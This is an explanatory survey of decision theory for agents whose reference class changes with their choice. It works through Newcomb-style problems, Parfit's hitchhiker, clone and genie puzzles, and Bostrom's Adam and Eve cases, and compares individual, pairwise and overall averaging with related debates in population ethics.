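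His simplest example is an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It puts in the million for every participant if most of the population would take one box, and for none otherwise. Suppose the participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, and one of them considers these equally likely and sees herself as typical. If she takes one box, her credence that most people do so should be (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7. Taking one box is therefore good evidence that the million is there, even though nobody has modelled her and her reference class contains only herself under either option.

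In Newcomb's problem, the reference class is fixed even when the predictor simulates the participant. The simulated and original participants both face the boxes whichever option they take, so R(one box) and R(two boxes) have the same two members. The choice affects only what is in the opaque box. Simulation therefore makes you uncertain which participant you are without making the class depend on your choice. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver who forecasts by simulation creates both the uncertainty and the dependence, because the simulated hitchhiker always faces the demand for payment and the real one faces it only if the simulated one pays.

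The predictor's procedure can also make the reference class depend on the choice. Neal considers a predictor who runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, and finds that a participant may then do best to choose at random. If the number of simulations is set in advance, the class is still fixed. But suppose the predictor stops as soon as two simulations agree, and the simulations are accurate except for the outcome of any coin the participant tosses. A participant who always makes the same choice then has two simulated counterparts. If the participant tosses a coin, the first two simulations disagree half the time and the predictor runs a third, so there are 2.5 counterparts on average.

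### Existing because of what people like you choose

A choice can seem to affect whether you exist. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post online by February 2011, a trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes with $100 in each, and you may take both or only box B. Omega then explains that a god named Prometheus looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to take box B alone. Like the hitchhiker's driver, Prometheus rewards those he expects to choose a certain way, but the reward is existence instead of a lift. His forecasts were very good but not perfect. If we treat them as perfect, R(B alone) contains you and R(both) is empty.

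The post then replaces Prometheus with evolution. You exist because your ancestors had children, and you have inherited their tendencies. So it seems that anyone who would take box B to please Prometheus should also have as many children as possible and do whatever else natural selection favours, however immoral. The author did not want anyone to act on this argument and asked readers to refute it.

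Several commenters replied that evolution produces the descendants of those who reproduced, without modeling anyone, so having no children does not make you any less likely to have been born. Another commenter compared the argument to the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Genes may affect both whether your ancestors had children and whether you want them, but your decision does not affect your genes. These replies are right because your ancestors had different inputs and no forecast of your choice. In this case, your choice therefore leaves your reference class unchanged and affects only what happens to you and your possible descendants.

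Another reply was that your existence already proves your parents chose to have a child, so your choice cannot settle anything. The author answered that the same reasoning implies you should take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where you can see the million. Causal decision theorists accept that result, but followers of updateless or functional decision theory do not, so the latter cannot use this reply.

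Schwarz presents a similar case as an objection to FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant chance that he would not exist, and he values existing, even miserably. So FDT recommends that he have children.

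Schwarz gives no numbers, but suppose life without children is worth 100 to him, life with them is worth 60, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose there is a 50% chance that his father followed FDT, and that his father would otherwise have had him anyway. His expected value is 60 if FDT recommends having children and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 if it recommends against. FDT therefore favours having children, whereas a causal decision theorist compares 100 with 60 and has none.

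If father and son share an input and the father followed FDT, R(children) contains both of them and R(no children) contains only the father. If their inputs differ but their decisions match, the son is in the same position as Alice when Bob wakes first, and R(no children) is empty for the son's input. In both cases the class changes with the choice, because the father's decision serves as a forecast of the son's.

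Most fathers don't provide that link. A father who had never heard of FDT, or who knew nothing comparable about his own father, was not solving the same problem, so FDT gives the son no reason to treat his choice as settling his father's. This reply means that FDT doesn't give strange advice to actual families, but it doesn't answer the case as Schwarz describes it. In that case, a defender of FDT can only say that the son's own values favour 60 for certain over an even chance of 100 or nothing. Schwarz complains that followers of FDT lead much worse lives, but his comparison includes only people who exist. The advice will still look perverse to those who think that a man who already exists should disregard the chance of never having existed.

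### How much a change can matter

The calculation that follows does not come from Leong or from any of the other authors, but it needs only the definition of an average. Let the common core consist of the instances that are in the class under every option being compared. Suppose that a share e of R(X) lies outside the core, that each member is equally likely to be you, and that every payoff lies between −M and M. Write a for the average payoff in the core when the choice is X, and b for the average payoff among the other members of R(X). The average over the whole class is then

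V(X) = (1 − e)a + eb = a + e(b − a).

Since a and b both lie between −M and M, they differ by at most 2M, so V(X) differs from a by at most 2Me. This is the largest error you can make by evaluating X by the core alone and ignoring everyone else in R(X). When you compare two options, each score can be off by up to 2Me, where e is now the larger of the two shares. Ignoring the other members therefore cannot change which option ranks higher if the core averages differ by more than 4Me.

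In the original umbrella example, carrying the umbrella scored 5, leaving it at home scored 4, and no utility was above 10. With M = 10, the ranking cannot change as long as e is below 1/40, or 2.5%. If the only possible outsiders are future simulations of you on that doorstep, with a share of one in a million, the two scores together can move by at most 0.00004. So even if almost every choice changes the class, as Leong claims, the change may almost never affect which option ranks higher.

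This protection can fail if the share outside the core is large or the stakes are high. In the Evil Genie puzzle with 999 clones, 99.9% of R(prize) lies outside the core. Even if only one member in a million lies outside the core, the average could move by 2,000 when payoffs can be as bad as −1,000,000,000.

A large e does not always affect the choice, because the shift also depends on how the outsiders fare. When all 100 imperfect hitchhikers pay, 99% of R(pay) lies outside the core, but everyone has 950, so the average is 950 with or without the outsiders. The bound does not cover people whom an option excludes from the class, such as the hitchhikers left in the desert. Counting them requires averaging over a different set.

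Unpredictable changes often don't affect the ranking either. Suppose half of each class is simulated copies, different ones for X and for Y, and you have no reason to expect either group to do better. The difference between the two options' scores is then half the difference in the core, and it still favours the same option. Parfit similarly advises that when we cannot predict the effects of our choice, we may treat future people as if it did not affect who they are.

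MacAskill and Mogensen show that this depends on counting gains and losses equally. They imagine magical dice that earn you $1 when rolled, but also save a life on a low total and kill someone on a high one. Someone who averages outcomes may think the two chances cancel out. On the ordinary moral view that harming is worse than failing to help, they don't cancel, and you shouldn't roll. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who holds that view should do as little as possible, since almost any act has unpredictable victims. The bound of 2Me also applies only to averages. If an agent adds up payoffs instead, each extra member can change the total by as much as M, however large the class is.

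An infinite universe would make the second premise true without any simulations. Neal quotes Bostrom's argument that in a large enough universe every possible observation gets made, because brains in every possible state eventually form by chance, for example from clouds of gas. Infinitely many instances would then have your input, whichever option you chose. Neal prefers to set such universes aside when testing principles of reasoning, because he thinks extreme thought experiments tend to produce false paradoxes.

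If we do consider them, neither the average payoff nor the share e has a definite value until we say how to measure it. One natural method is to take ever larger regions of space and see whether the share approaches a limit. If only your act varied, the limit would be zero, because one act can affect only a limited region. But in R(X) every instance with your input chooses X, and each affects its own surroundings. Suppose that, for each instance that arises whatever anyone chooses, X leads on average to one later simulated copy and Y leads to none. Then half of R(X) is outside the core, although both classes are infinite. So the class can change with your choice even when there are copies under every option, and whether the change matters still depends on how many more copies each choice creates and what happens to them.

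## Averaging over those who would be you under each option

Since the list of agents who might be you depends on the option, one response is to write a separate list for each option. Leong calls this method individual averages. To score an option X, find R(X) and average what its members receive. Then do the same for the next option with its own list, and choose the option with the highest score. In symbols,

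V(X) = Σ uᵢ(X) / |R(X)|,

where the sum runs over the members of R(X) and |R(X)| is their number. If the class is fixed, this is the ordinary recipe. The score of an option depends only on what would happen under that option, so the scores always give a consistent ranking, and adding a third option can't reverse the order of the other two.

Chance complicates the averaging, because R(X) may have different members after heads and after tails. One way to handle this is to pool the instances from all the possible worlds. For each chance outcome w, let n(w) be the number of members of R(X) and T(w) their total payoff. The pooled score is

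V(X) = Σ P(w)T(w) / Σ P(w)n(w),

which weights instances as a thirder does. The alternative is to work out the average T(w)/n(w) within each world that has any members, and then average these figures by the probabilities of the worlds, rescaled to add up to 1. This weights instances as a halfer does.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which the weights differ. A predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is therefore one instance of the agent after heads and two after tails. Pooling the instances gives a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation, and averaging within worlds gives 1/4.

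Averaging within worlds first can lead to a different decision than pooling instances across worlds. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the Dilution Genie can make clones. If you take $1,000,001, the average payoff is $1,000,001 after heads, when you are alone, and $2 after tails, when there are a million of you. Averaging within worlds first gives about $500,000. Pooling divides an expected total of $1,500,000.50 by an expected 500,000.5 instances, which gives about $3. The smaller prize scores $10 under both methods, so only someone who pools would take it.

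### Scores for the standard problems

For the 100 imperfect hitchhikers, paying scores 950. Refusing scores 1,000, because only number 100 is then in town, so refusing has the higher individual average. But before the driver arrives, refusing is worth only 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to a hitchhiker who doesn't know his number, and paying is worth 950. Making the driver more reliable doesn't help. If he erred once in a million times, refusing would be worth 0.001 beforehand and would still score 1,000.

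Retro blackmail has an imperfect version too. Suppose paying costs 100, the victim loses 1,000 if the blackmailer carries out the threat, and he threatens everyone who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. Everyone in R(refuse) loses 1,000, so individual averages recommend paying. But before anyone knows whether they will be threatened, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for those who would refuse and 100 for those who would pay. Someone who follows the method refuses to pay the driver and pays the blackmailer, although they would have wanted to commit to the opposite in both cases.

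For the ten sleepers, button 1 scores −1, because the only member of the class gets a shock. Button 2 scores (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the sleepers press it. Before going to sleep, each of them would have preferred everyone to press button 1, because button 1 gives each sleeper a 10% chance of a shock, worth −0.1, while button 2 is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

In the Dilution Genie problem, the larger sum, $1,000,001, scores $2 and the smaller one scores $10. The larger sum would score higher if there were few clones, but its score falls below $10 once there are 111,111 of them, even though each clone gains a dollar. For the Evil Genie, let the prize be worth 1,000,000, torture −1,000,000 and the eggs −10. The prize scores −998,000 with 999 clones, so you ask for the eggs, but it scores 0 with one clone, so you ask for the prize.

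| Problem | Scores under individual averages | Recommended choice | Ex ante values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect hitchhiker | Pay 950, refuse 1,000 | Refuse | Pay 950, refuse 10 |
| Imperfect blackmail | Pay −100, refuse −1,000 | Pay | Pay −100, refuse −10 |
| Ten sleepers | Button 1 −1, button 2 −0.8 | Button 2 | Button 1 −0.1, button 2 −0.8 |
| Dilution Genie | Larger sum $2, smaller sum $10 | Smaller sum | Depend on whether clones count |
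| Evil Genie | Prize −998,000, eggs −10 | Eggs | Depend on whether clones count |

The method goes wrong in the hitchhiker problem because an option can score well by leaving people who fare badly out of the class. Hitchhiker number 37 exists whichever option they all choose. His 950 counts towards the score if they pay, but his 0 does not count if they refuse and he dies in the desert. Leong finds it counterintuitive that someone who exists under both options could count when we evaluate one but not the other.

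The same fault can make an option look too bad. Button 1 leaves nine sleepers undisturbed, and their payoffs of 0 would raise its score if they were counted. In general, suppose a share s of a fixed group is in the class when the choice is X, with an average payoff of a, and the rest have an average payoff of b. The average for the whole group is sa + (1 − s)b. The method gives a, which is too high by (1 − s)(a − b). This error is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 for refusing the driver and 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 for button 1, whose score is therefore too low.

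### When the class is empty

With a perfect driver or a perfect blackmailer, R(refuse) is empty, so the formula divides zero by zero. To get a recommendation, we need a further rule for empty classes.

Suppose we give an empty class a score of 0. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change an agent's preferences. On the scale used so far, death in the desert is 0, so paying scores 950, refusing scores 0, and the hitchhiker pays. If we take 1,000 off every payoff, reaching town for free is 0 and death is −1,000. Paying then scores −50, but refusing still scores 0 because its class is empty, so the hitchhiker refuses and dies. Leong rejects the rule for this reason. In retro blackmail, the rule gives the right answer if an undisturbed life counts as 0. If we instead count the victim's whole wealth of, say, 10,000, paying scores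 9,900 and refusing scores 0, so the victim pays.

Another rule removes any option whose class is empty. The hitchhiker must then pay, which is the right answer. But the blackmail victim must also pay, because the rule removes refusal, the option that would have prevented the threat.

One could also treat a perfect predictor as the limit of increasingly reliable predictors. Refusing to pay the driver scores 1,000 at every error rate above zero, so the limit is 1,000, and the hitchhiker refuses and dies. Refusing to pay the blackmailer scores −1,000 at every such rate, so the victim pays.

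If the hitchhiker can randomise, there is also no policy that maximises the average payoff of those who reach town. Suppose the driver knows the probability p with which the hitchhiker will pay, and gives the lift with that probability. Those who reach town then have an average payoff of 950p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 − 50p, which rises as p falls. For any p above 0, the hitchhiker can improve this score by making payment a little less likely, but at p = 0 nobody reaches town and there is no score. His ex ante value is p(1,000 − 50p), which is highest at p = 1, where it is 950. At p = 1%, his score is 999.5 but his ex ante value is about 10.

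A better rule gives an empty class the payoff of the person whom the option keeps out of it. The hitchhiker's empty class would get the value of dying in the desert and the victim's would get the value of an undisturbed life, so both would choose well on any scale. But this rule counts someone who doesn't receive the input. If the hitchhiker's death counts when the driver predicts perfectly, it is hard to see why the deaths of 99 hitchhikers should stop counting as soon as one refuser gets a lift.

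### What someone already in town knows

A defender of individual averages can reply that a hitchhiker in town knows he has been rescued, so the payoffs of those in the desert are not among those he might receive. In a discussion of the version with one hitchhiker, Leong numbered the possible worlds from 1 to 100, with world 100 being the one where the driver stops for anybody. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay and finds himself in town can infer that he is in world 100. Leong suggested that he arguably needs to care only about the hitchhiker in that world. One objection is that the hitchhiker would earlier have committed himself to paying. Leong answered that the hitchhiker now has information he lacked then.

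The reply has some force when the agent has the information before choosing, and a hitchhiker does know he is in town. But individual averages also use information he gets only from his choice. He doesn't know he is in world 100 until he has decided to refuse.

This affects the scores in the ten-sleeper case. Suppose a sleeper wakes with credence q that she is the first. Button 1 gives the first sleeper −1 and a later one nothing, so its expected payoff is −q. Button 2 gives +1 to the first and −1 to a later one, so its expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. If she uses the same q for both buttons, she should press button 2 when q is above 1/3 and button 1 when it is below. No single q produces the scores −1 and −0.8. The individual averages correspond to q = 1 for button 1, because only the first sleeper wakes if they all press it, and q = 1/10 for button 2. If she used q = 1/10 for both,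 the values would be −0.1 and −0.8, and she would press button 1.

### The act as evidence of who you are

Letting q depend on the button is evidential reasoning applied to one's own identity. For an evidential decision theorist who is uncertain which instance she is, the value of X is

Σ P(I am i, given that I choose X) × uᵢ(X).

If all the instances decide alike, choosing X rules out being anyone outside R(X). If you are equally likely to be each member of R(X), each has probability 1/|R(X)|, and the formula becomes the one for individual averages. A causal decision theorist keeps her probability of being each instance fixed when she compares acts, because her act can't change which instance she is.

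*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines an evidential score that avoids the failure in the hitchhiker problem. A player supposes that if she takes an action now, she takes it at every position in her information set, the positions she can't tell apart from her present one. She then weights the payoff of each complete course of play that passes through the set by the probability of that course, divided by the probability that play reaches the set. Tewolde and colleagues call this way of assigning probabilities generalized double halving.

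The division does not change the ranking of actions in their games. The player's action at an information set cannot change the chance that she reaches it for the first time, so she divides every action's value by the same number. An evidential reasoner with these beliefs therefore ranks her actions as she would have at the outset, holding her policy at other information sets fixed.

The hitchhiker problem violates this condition because, given the driver's forecast, someone who will pay reaches town with probability 1 and someone who won't reaches it with probability 0.01. Dividing the ex ante values by those probabilities gives 950/1 = 950 for paying and 10/0.01 = 1,000 for refusing, the same scores that individual averages produce. Fitting the problem into Tewolde and colleagues' framework would require representing the forecast as a decision by the hitchhiker, for instance one made in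 a simulation.

Their score also counts the player's total payoff from the whole game, without dividing it among her wakings. So in the earlier game where pressing Right brings Beauty a second waking, she presses Right, for a total of 4 against 3. Individual averages count only the payoff at each waking and favour Left by 3 to 2. A changing class therefore need not mislead an evidential reasoner who counts her total payoff, provided that her choice can't prevent her first waking.

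Evidential reasoning has weaknesses even when the class is fixed. Individual averages avoid the double counting that misled the evidential thirder in Conitzer's game, because they count each member's payoff only once. Some philosophers had argued that halfers could avoid Dutch books by adopting evidential decision theory, but Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs one that works against both evidential halfers and evidential thirders. His argument requires Beauty to treat an act as evidence about what she does when she has different but symmetrical information. Individual averages do not require this assumption when everyone in the class has the same input. The case of the ten sleepers requires a similar assumption if they remember their names, because Alice must then treat her choice as evidence about what Bob does with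 a different input.

### Adam and Eve

If an act is evidence about how many observers there are, it can also seem to be evidence about unrelated events. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* examines what follows from SSA with a universal reference class, which contains every intelligent observer, past, present or future. In his examples, Adam and Eve, the first two people, know that if they have a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants.

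A serpent tells Adam and Eve that they can make love without worrying about pregnancy. If Eve has no child, there will only ever be two people, so Adam and Eve are certain to be among the first two. If she has one, there will be over two billion people, and the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of the first two is less than one in a billion. Suppose the ordinary risk of pregnancy is one half. After taking their early place in history into account, Adam and Eve should put the risk at less than one in a billion.

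Adam then thinks of a way to avoid hunting. He and Eve, who now have a foolproof method of producing a child, firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of this is ordinarily one in 10,000, but a billion-to-one factor against their having descendants raises Adam's credence that a deer will appear to about 99.999%. In another version, Adam has already shuffled a deck of cards, and the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can then be almost certain that it is, as if they had changed the past.

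Bostrom's class is much wider than R(X). Adam's descendants know that they are not the first man, so they don't have his input. A class limited to people with Adam's input contains only Adam whether or not he has children, and his credence in the deer stays at one in 10,000. Bostrom's case resembles individual averages because Adam conditions his beliefs on how many observers there would be, given what he has decided. But he uses this information differently from someone facing the genie, who doesn't know who they are and so is more likely to be a clone if the class is larger. Adam knows he is the first man, and infers that the class is probably small.

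Bostrom replies that Adam's resolution is a sign of the deer and not its cause, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. He also argues that the trick would almost certainly fail. People who live after Adam can say this because they know he had descendants. Adam doesn't know he will have any, so he can rationally expect a deer and still be wrong. Bostrom adds that any probabilistic rule misleads people in unusual positions. If 90 of 100 prisoners are in blue cells and 10 in red, and each bets that his cell is blue, ten of them lose even though betting on blue was good advice.

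The philosopher John Leslie does not accept that Eve may ignore the risk. He holds that the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant future is already as good as determined. Bostrom considers determinism irrelevant, and says that in any case we can test SSA by asking what it would imply in a world we knew was deterministic. Milan Ćirković has suggested that nobody could be sure enough of all the conditions in such stories, such as that no aliens exist. Bostrom answers that more realistic numbers would shrink the probability shifts but not remove them.

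Distinguishing signs from causes defends SSA against the charge of implying magic, but it doesn't help an evidential decision theorist, who treats a sign as enough reason to act. Bostrom considers an all-powerful world government in the year 2100, called UN++, which learns of a possible series of dangerous gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. For each burst, it resolves that if the burst happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived. If the colonies for a single burst would multiply that total by 1,000, then given the plan, the government's credence in the burst falls from 90% to (0.9/1,000) / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1), or about 0.9%. Evidential decision theory recommends the plan if the burst would be bad enough.

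Causal decision theory rejects the plan if a mere correlation between the plan and the bursts would not count as causation. If it would, the government can't tell whether it has power over the bursts until it knows what it will decide. If it expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think it has this power, so it should adopt the plan. If it expects not to, it has no such reason. Bostrom calls this a somewhat degenerate problem, in which the government should do whatever it first guesses it will do.

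In Bostrom's last example, an amateur scientist named Joe is the only observer so far. Joe builds a quantum device with a 10% chance of producing each digit, and connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is zero, in which case there will never be other observers. Under SSA, Joe's credence in a zero should be about 99.9%. This seems to break the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that your credence in an event should match its known objective chance. Bostrom thinks it does not, because the rule doesn't apply to someone with inadmissible information, and he counts Joe's knowledge of his own place in history as inadmissible.

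Bostrom still finds the advice to Eve, Adam and Joe deeply counterintuitive. He allows that someone who accepts it may keep the universal class, but he prefers a theory in which the class can depend on what observers know about their own position. If Adam's class includes only those who know that they are the first man, the number of his descendants no longer affects his credence that the deer will appear. Narrowing the class this way does not help people who face a genie or reach town with an imperfect driver, because everyone in their class already has the same input and the membership still depends on the choice.

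## Averaging over one set shared by several options

Individual averages recommend refusing the imperfect driver because they leave out the 99 hitchhikers who would die in the desert. Leong also considered two methods that count the same people on both sides of a comparison. Pairwise averages compare two options over everyone who is in the class under at least one of the two. Overall averages score every option over everyone who is in the class under at least one available option. If S is the shared set, the score of X is

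V(X) = Σ uᵢ(X) / |S|,

where the sum runs over the members of S. For a pairwise comparison of X and Y, S is R(X) ∪ R(Y), the set of people who belong to R(X), R(Y) or both. For overall averages, S is the union of the classes for all the options. Anyone who doesn't exist under X counts as 0.

The methods differ only when there are more than two options, so they give the same scores in the standard problems. (In the imperfect blackmail problem, suppose there are 100 possible victims, one of whom the blackmailer threatens in any case.)

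| Problem | Scores over the shared set | Recommended choice |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect hitchhiker | Pay 950, refuse 10 | Pay |
| Perfect hitchhiker | Pay 950, refuse 0 | Pay |
| Imperfect blackmail | Pay −100, refuse −10 | Refuse |
| Perfect blackmail | Pay −100, refuse 0 | Refuse |
| Ten sleepers | Button 1 −0.1, button 2 −0.8 | Button 1 |
| Evil Genie, 999 clones | Prize −998,000, eggs −0.01 | Eggs |
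| Dilution Genie | Larger sum $2, smaller sum $0.00001 | Larger sum |

In the hitchhiker, blackmail and sleeper problems, these scores equal the ex ante values, because the shared set contains everyone who takes part. Using a shared set also avoids the problem of an empty class. The perfect hitchhiker is in the set because he would reach town if he paid, so the score for refusing includes his death. If we subtract 1,000 from every payoff, he still pays, because paying scores −50 and refusing scores −1,000.

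When options are averaged over a shared set, an option must score higher if everyone in the set does better under it. This isn't guaranteed when each option is averaged over its own set. Suppose X gives two people 10 and 2, and both are in its set. Y gives them 9 and 1, and only the first is in its set. Both do worse under Y, but Y scores 9 and X scores 6. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, find a similar fault in a theory from population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people exist. The theory adds up the average welfare of each generation. It can rank one outcome above another even when the same people exist in both and all of them are worse off in the higher-ranked one. This can happen only if some people belong to different generations in the two outcomes, since otherwise every generation's average would fall.

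### When the averages reduce to totals

Suppose that, under each option, everyone outside the class gets 0. Let T(X) be the total payoff of the members of R(X). The other members of S add nothing to the sum, so

V(X) = T(X) / |S|.

All the options share the same S, so dividing by |S| doesn't change their order. Both methods therefore rank options by total payoff. Since T(X) depends only on what happens under X, the ranking can't contain a cycle such as A beating C, C beating B and B beating A. Adding another option may enlarge S, but it doesn't change the order of the existing options.

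Individual averages divide T(X) by |R(X)|, which can differ between options, and this is why they favoured pressing Left in the game where Beauty gets 3 for ending the experiment on Monday or 2 at each of two wakings. Over a shared set of two wakings, Left scores 3/2 and Right scores 4/2, so she presses Right. Dividing by the size of the class also makes individual averages vulnerable to what population ethicists call the Egyptology objection. On a view that maximises average welfare, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Tarsney and colleagues describe the general problem as one where the value of adding a life depends on seemingly irrelevant facts about other lives. When the methods reduce to totals, an extra clone with $1 adds $1 however much the others have.

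People outside the class don't all have to get 0 for the ranking to be consistent. Let cᵢ be the payoff of person i when they are outside the class, and suppose it is the same whichever option leaves them out. (If no option leaves them out, let cᵢ be 0.) The total over S is then

Σ cᵢ, over everyone in S, plus Σ (uᵢ(X) − cᵢ), over the members of R(X).

The first sum is the same for every option in the comparison. The ranking therefore depends only on how much the members of each class gain by being in it, and again there can be no cycles or reversals. Cycles and reversals can arise only if someone's payoff outside the class depends on which option excludes them.

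When outcomes depend on chance, this result requires pooling instances across the possible worlds. Averaging within each world first can reverse the ranking even when everyone outside the class gets 0. Suppose one person chooses between two bets on a fair coin. A pays 3 after heads and nothing after tails, and B pays nothing after heads and 4 after tails, so B wins by 2 to 1.5. Now add an option C that nobody has any reason to take, because it pays nothing, but that would create a second instance after tails. Under B, that instance doesn't exist and counts as 0, so the average after tails falls from 4 to 2 and B's score falls from 2 to 1. A still scores 1.5, so it now wins.

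### The value of not existing

In the genie problems, the result depends on treating non-existence as 0. The Dilution Genie's totals are $2,000,000 for the larger sum and $10 for the smaller one. Lowering every payoff by $5 should make no difference, but it changes the totals to −$3,000,000 and $5, so the smaller sum wins. The million people who exist under the larger sum lose $5 each, while under the smaller sum only the original loses $5, because the clones don't exist and stay at 0. Any reduction of more than about $2 reverses the ranking.

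The case for choosing the eggs in the Evil Genie problem also depends on the zero point. Suppose torture is exactly as good for a clone as never existing, so we have to add 1,000,000 to every payoff. The prize then totals 2,000,000 and the eggs total 999,990, so both methods now favour the prize. In the hitchhiker problem, by contrast, everyone exists under both options, so adding the same amount to every payoff raises both scores equally.

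To set the zero point, we would have to know what kind of life is exactly as good for someone as never existing. In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius (2009) discusses whether that comparison makes sense. John Broome argued that living can't be better for a person than never having lived. If it were, never having lived would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no one for it to be worse for. Arrhenius points out that, by the same argument, we couldn't say that a life of torment is worse for someone than not existing.

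He suggests asking instead what a guardian angel who cared only about the person's wellbeing would choose for them. The zero point would then be a life the angel was indifferent about. Arrhenius allows that this may not capture everything we ordinarily mean by "better for". The test also requires facts that the Dilution Genie puzzle leaves out, since a clone who receives $1 may be far above zero if they then live happily for fifty years, or far below it if they then die in pain.

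Agreeing on a zero point would still leave a problem for selfish agents. Suppose a genie offers you $1 or $10, and non-existence counts as $0. If the genie predicts that you will take $1, it creates 999,999 clones, who also take $1 each. Anyone who takes $10 ends up with $9 more than anyone who takes $1. Yet both methods recommend taking $1, because the total is $1,000,000 if you take $1 and only $10 if you take $10.

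This resembles what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Classical utilitarianism implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. A utilitarian can accept that as a claim about which world is better. But a selfish person who takes the $10 can't turn out to be one of the clones who were never created, so she has no selfish reason to care that they missed out on a dollar.

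Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, warns that counting non-existence as 0 can similarly lead to maximising total welfare. He is trying to develop the view that we ought not to create people with bad lives but don't have to create people with good ones. In one of his examples, Adam has a welfare of 10 whatever we do, and Eve either has 10 or never exists. If we measure harm as a loss of expected welfare and give non-existence a welfare of 0, Eve suffers a harm of 10 by not existing. We would then be obliged to create her, contrary to the view.

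### Cycles in pairwise averages

When people outside the class exist and have payoffs, pairwise averages can produce a cycle. Leong demonstrated this with the Staircase Prediction Problem, which has three options and seven identical clones who don't know which clone they are. A perfect predictor forecasts what clone 1 would choose on waking in town, and the forecast determines which clones wake in town and which wake on a plain. Those in town get a payoff for the option they choose, and those on the plain get one for the option they would have chosen in town.

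Each pairwise comparison covers six of the seven clones. B beats A by 2/6 to 1/6, C beats B by 1/6 to 0, and A beats C by 1/6 to 0. B's score is 2/6 against A but 0 against C because the two comparisons cover different sets of clones.

A smaller example with three clones is easier to check. The input is again waking in town. Under each option, one clone wakes there and a different clone gets paid.

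| Option | Clone in town | Payoff to clone 1 | Payoff to clone 2 | Payoff to clone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To compare A with B, we average over clones 1 and 2. A gives them nothing and B gives clone 1 a payoff of 1, so B wins by 1/2 to 0. To compare B with C, we average over clones 2 and 3. Only C gives either of them a payoff, so C wins by 1/2 to 0. To compare C with A, we average over clones 3 and 1, and A wins by the same margin. In each comparison, the losing option benefits only the clone left out of the average.

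Overall averages count all three clones and give each option 1/3. Individual averages give each option 0. Both produce a tie, which seems reasonable when the options are so alike. Under pairwise averages, each option loses to another. Whichever option the clones choose, removing one of the others should therefore make them switch. If they choose A, for example, removing C should make them switch to B, since B beats A when only those two are available.

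Arrhenius describes a similar cycle in population ethics. It arises from the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Suppose we add that existing is neither better nor worse for anyone than not existing. Let x, y and z be three groups of equal size, with these levels of welfare (Arrhenius draws the case as a diagram, and the figures here are only for illustration):

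| Outcome | Group x | Group y | Group z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Does not exist |
| B | Does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | Does not exist | 2 |

B is better than A for group y and worse for nobody, so B is the better outcome. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, with group z gaining, and A is better than C, with group x gaining.

Pairwise averages would not produce a cycle here, because a missing group counts as 0 and every outcome then totals 3. The person-affecting view leaves out people who exist in only one of the two outcomes, while pairwise averages leave out people who are in the class under neither option. Both leave out different people in different comparisons.

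One way to prevent the cycle is to say that two outcomes are incomparable whenever they are incomparable for somebody. Arrhenius objects that this would have absurd results. Suppose a vast number of people suffer horribly in one outcome, while in another they all have excellent lives and so does one additional person. Because of that person, we could not say that the second outcome is better. Refusing to compare options with different reference classes would have a similar problem, since one extra clone would block any comparison.

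A defender of pairwise averages could instead accept the cycles. In *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, Ross (2015) reports that Larry Temkin uses a person-affecting principle to argue against transitivity (if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C). Ross argues that each of Temkin's formulations of the principle faces serious problems, and proposes an alternative. Thomas accepts that "better than" is transitive but thinks "ought to choose over" may not be.

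Thomas illustrates this with the Harm Minimization View, which recommends the option that does the least total harm to the people who exist under it. The harm to a person is the largest amount by which they could have been better off under another available option.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| Act 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Act 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

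If only acts 1 and 2 are available, act 1 harms Adam by 5 and act 2 harms nobody, so we ought to choose act 2. If only acts 2 and 3 are available, act 2 harms Eve and Cain by 20 each and act 3 harms Adam by 10, so we ought to choose act 3. If only acts 3 and 1 are available, act 3 harms Adam by 5. Act 1 harms nobody, because Eve and Cain don't exist under it, so we ought to choose act 1.

This cycle has a moral rationale, because Eve can complain about an act only if she exists. The Staircase has no such rationale, because all seven clones exist and receive their payoffs whatever they choose. Nothing about the clones themselves explains why one of them should count in one comparison and not in the next.

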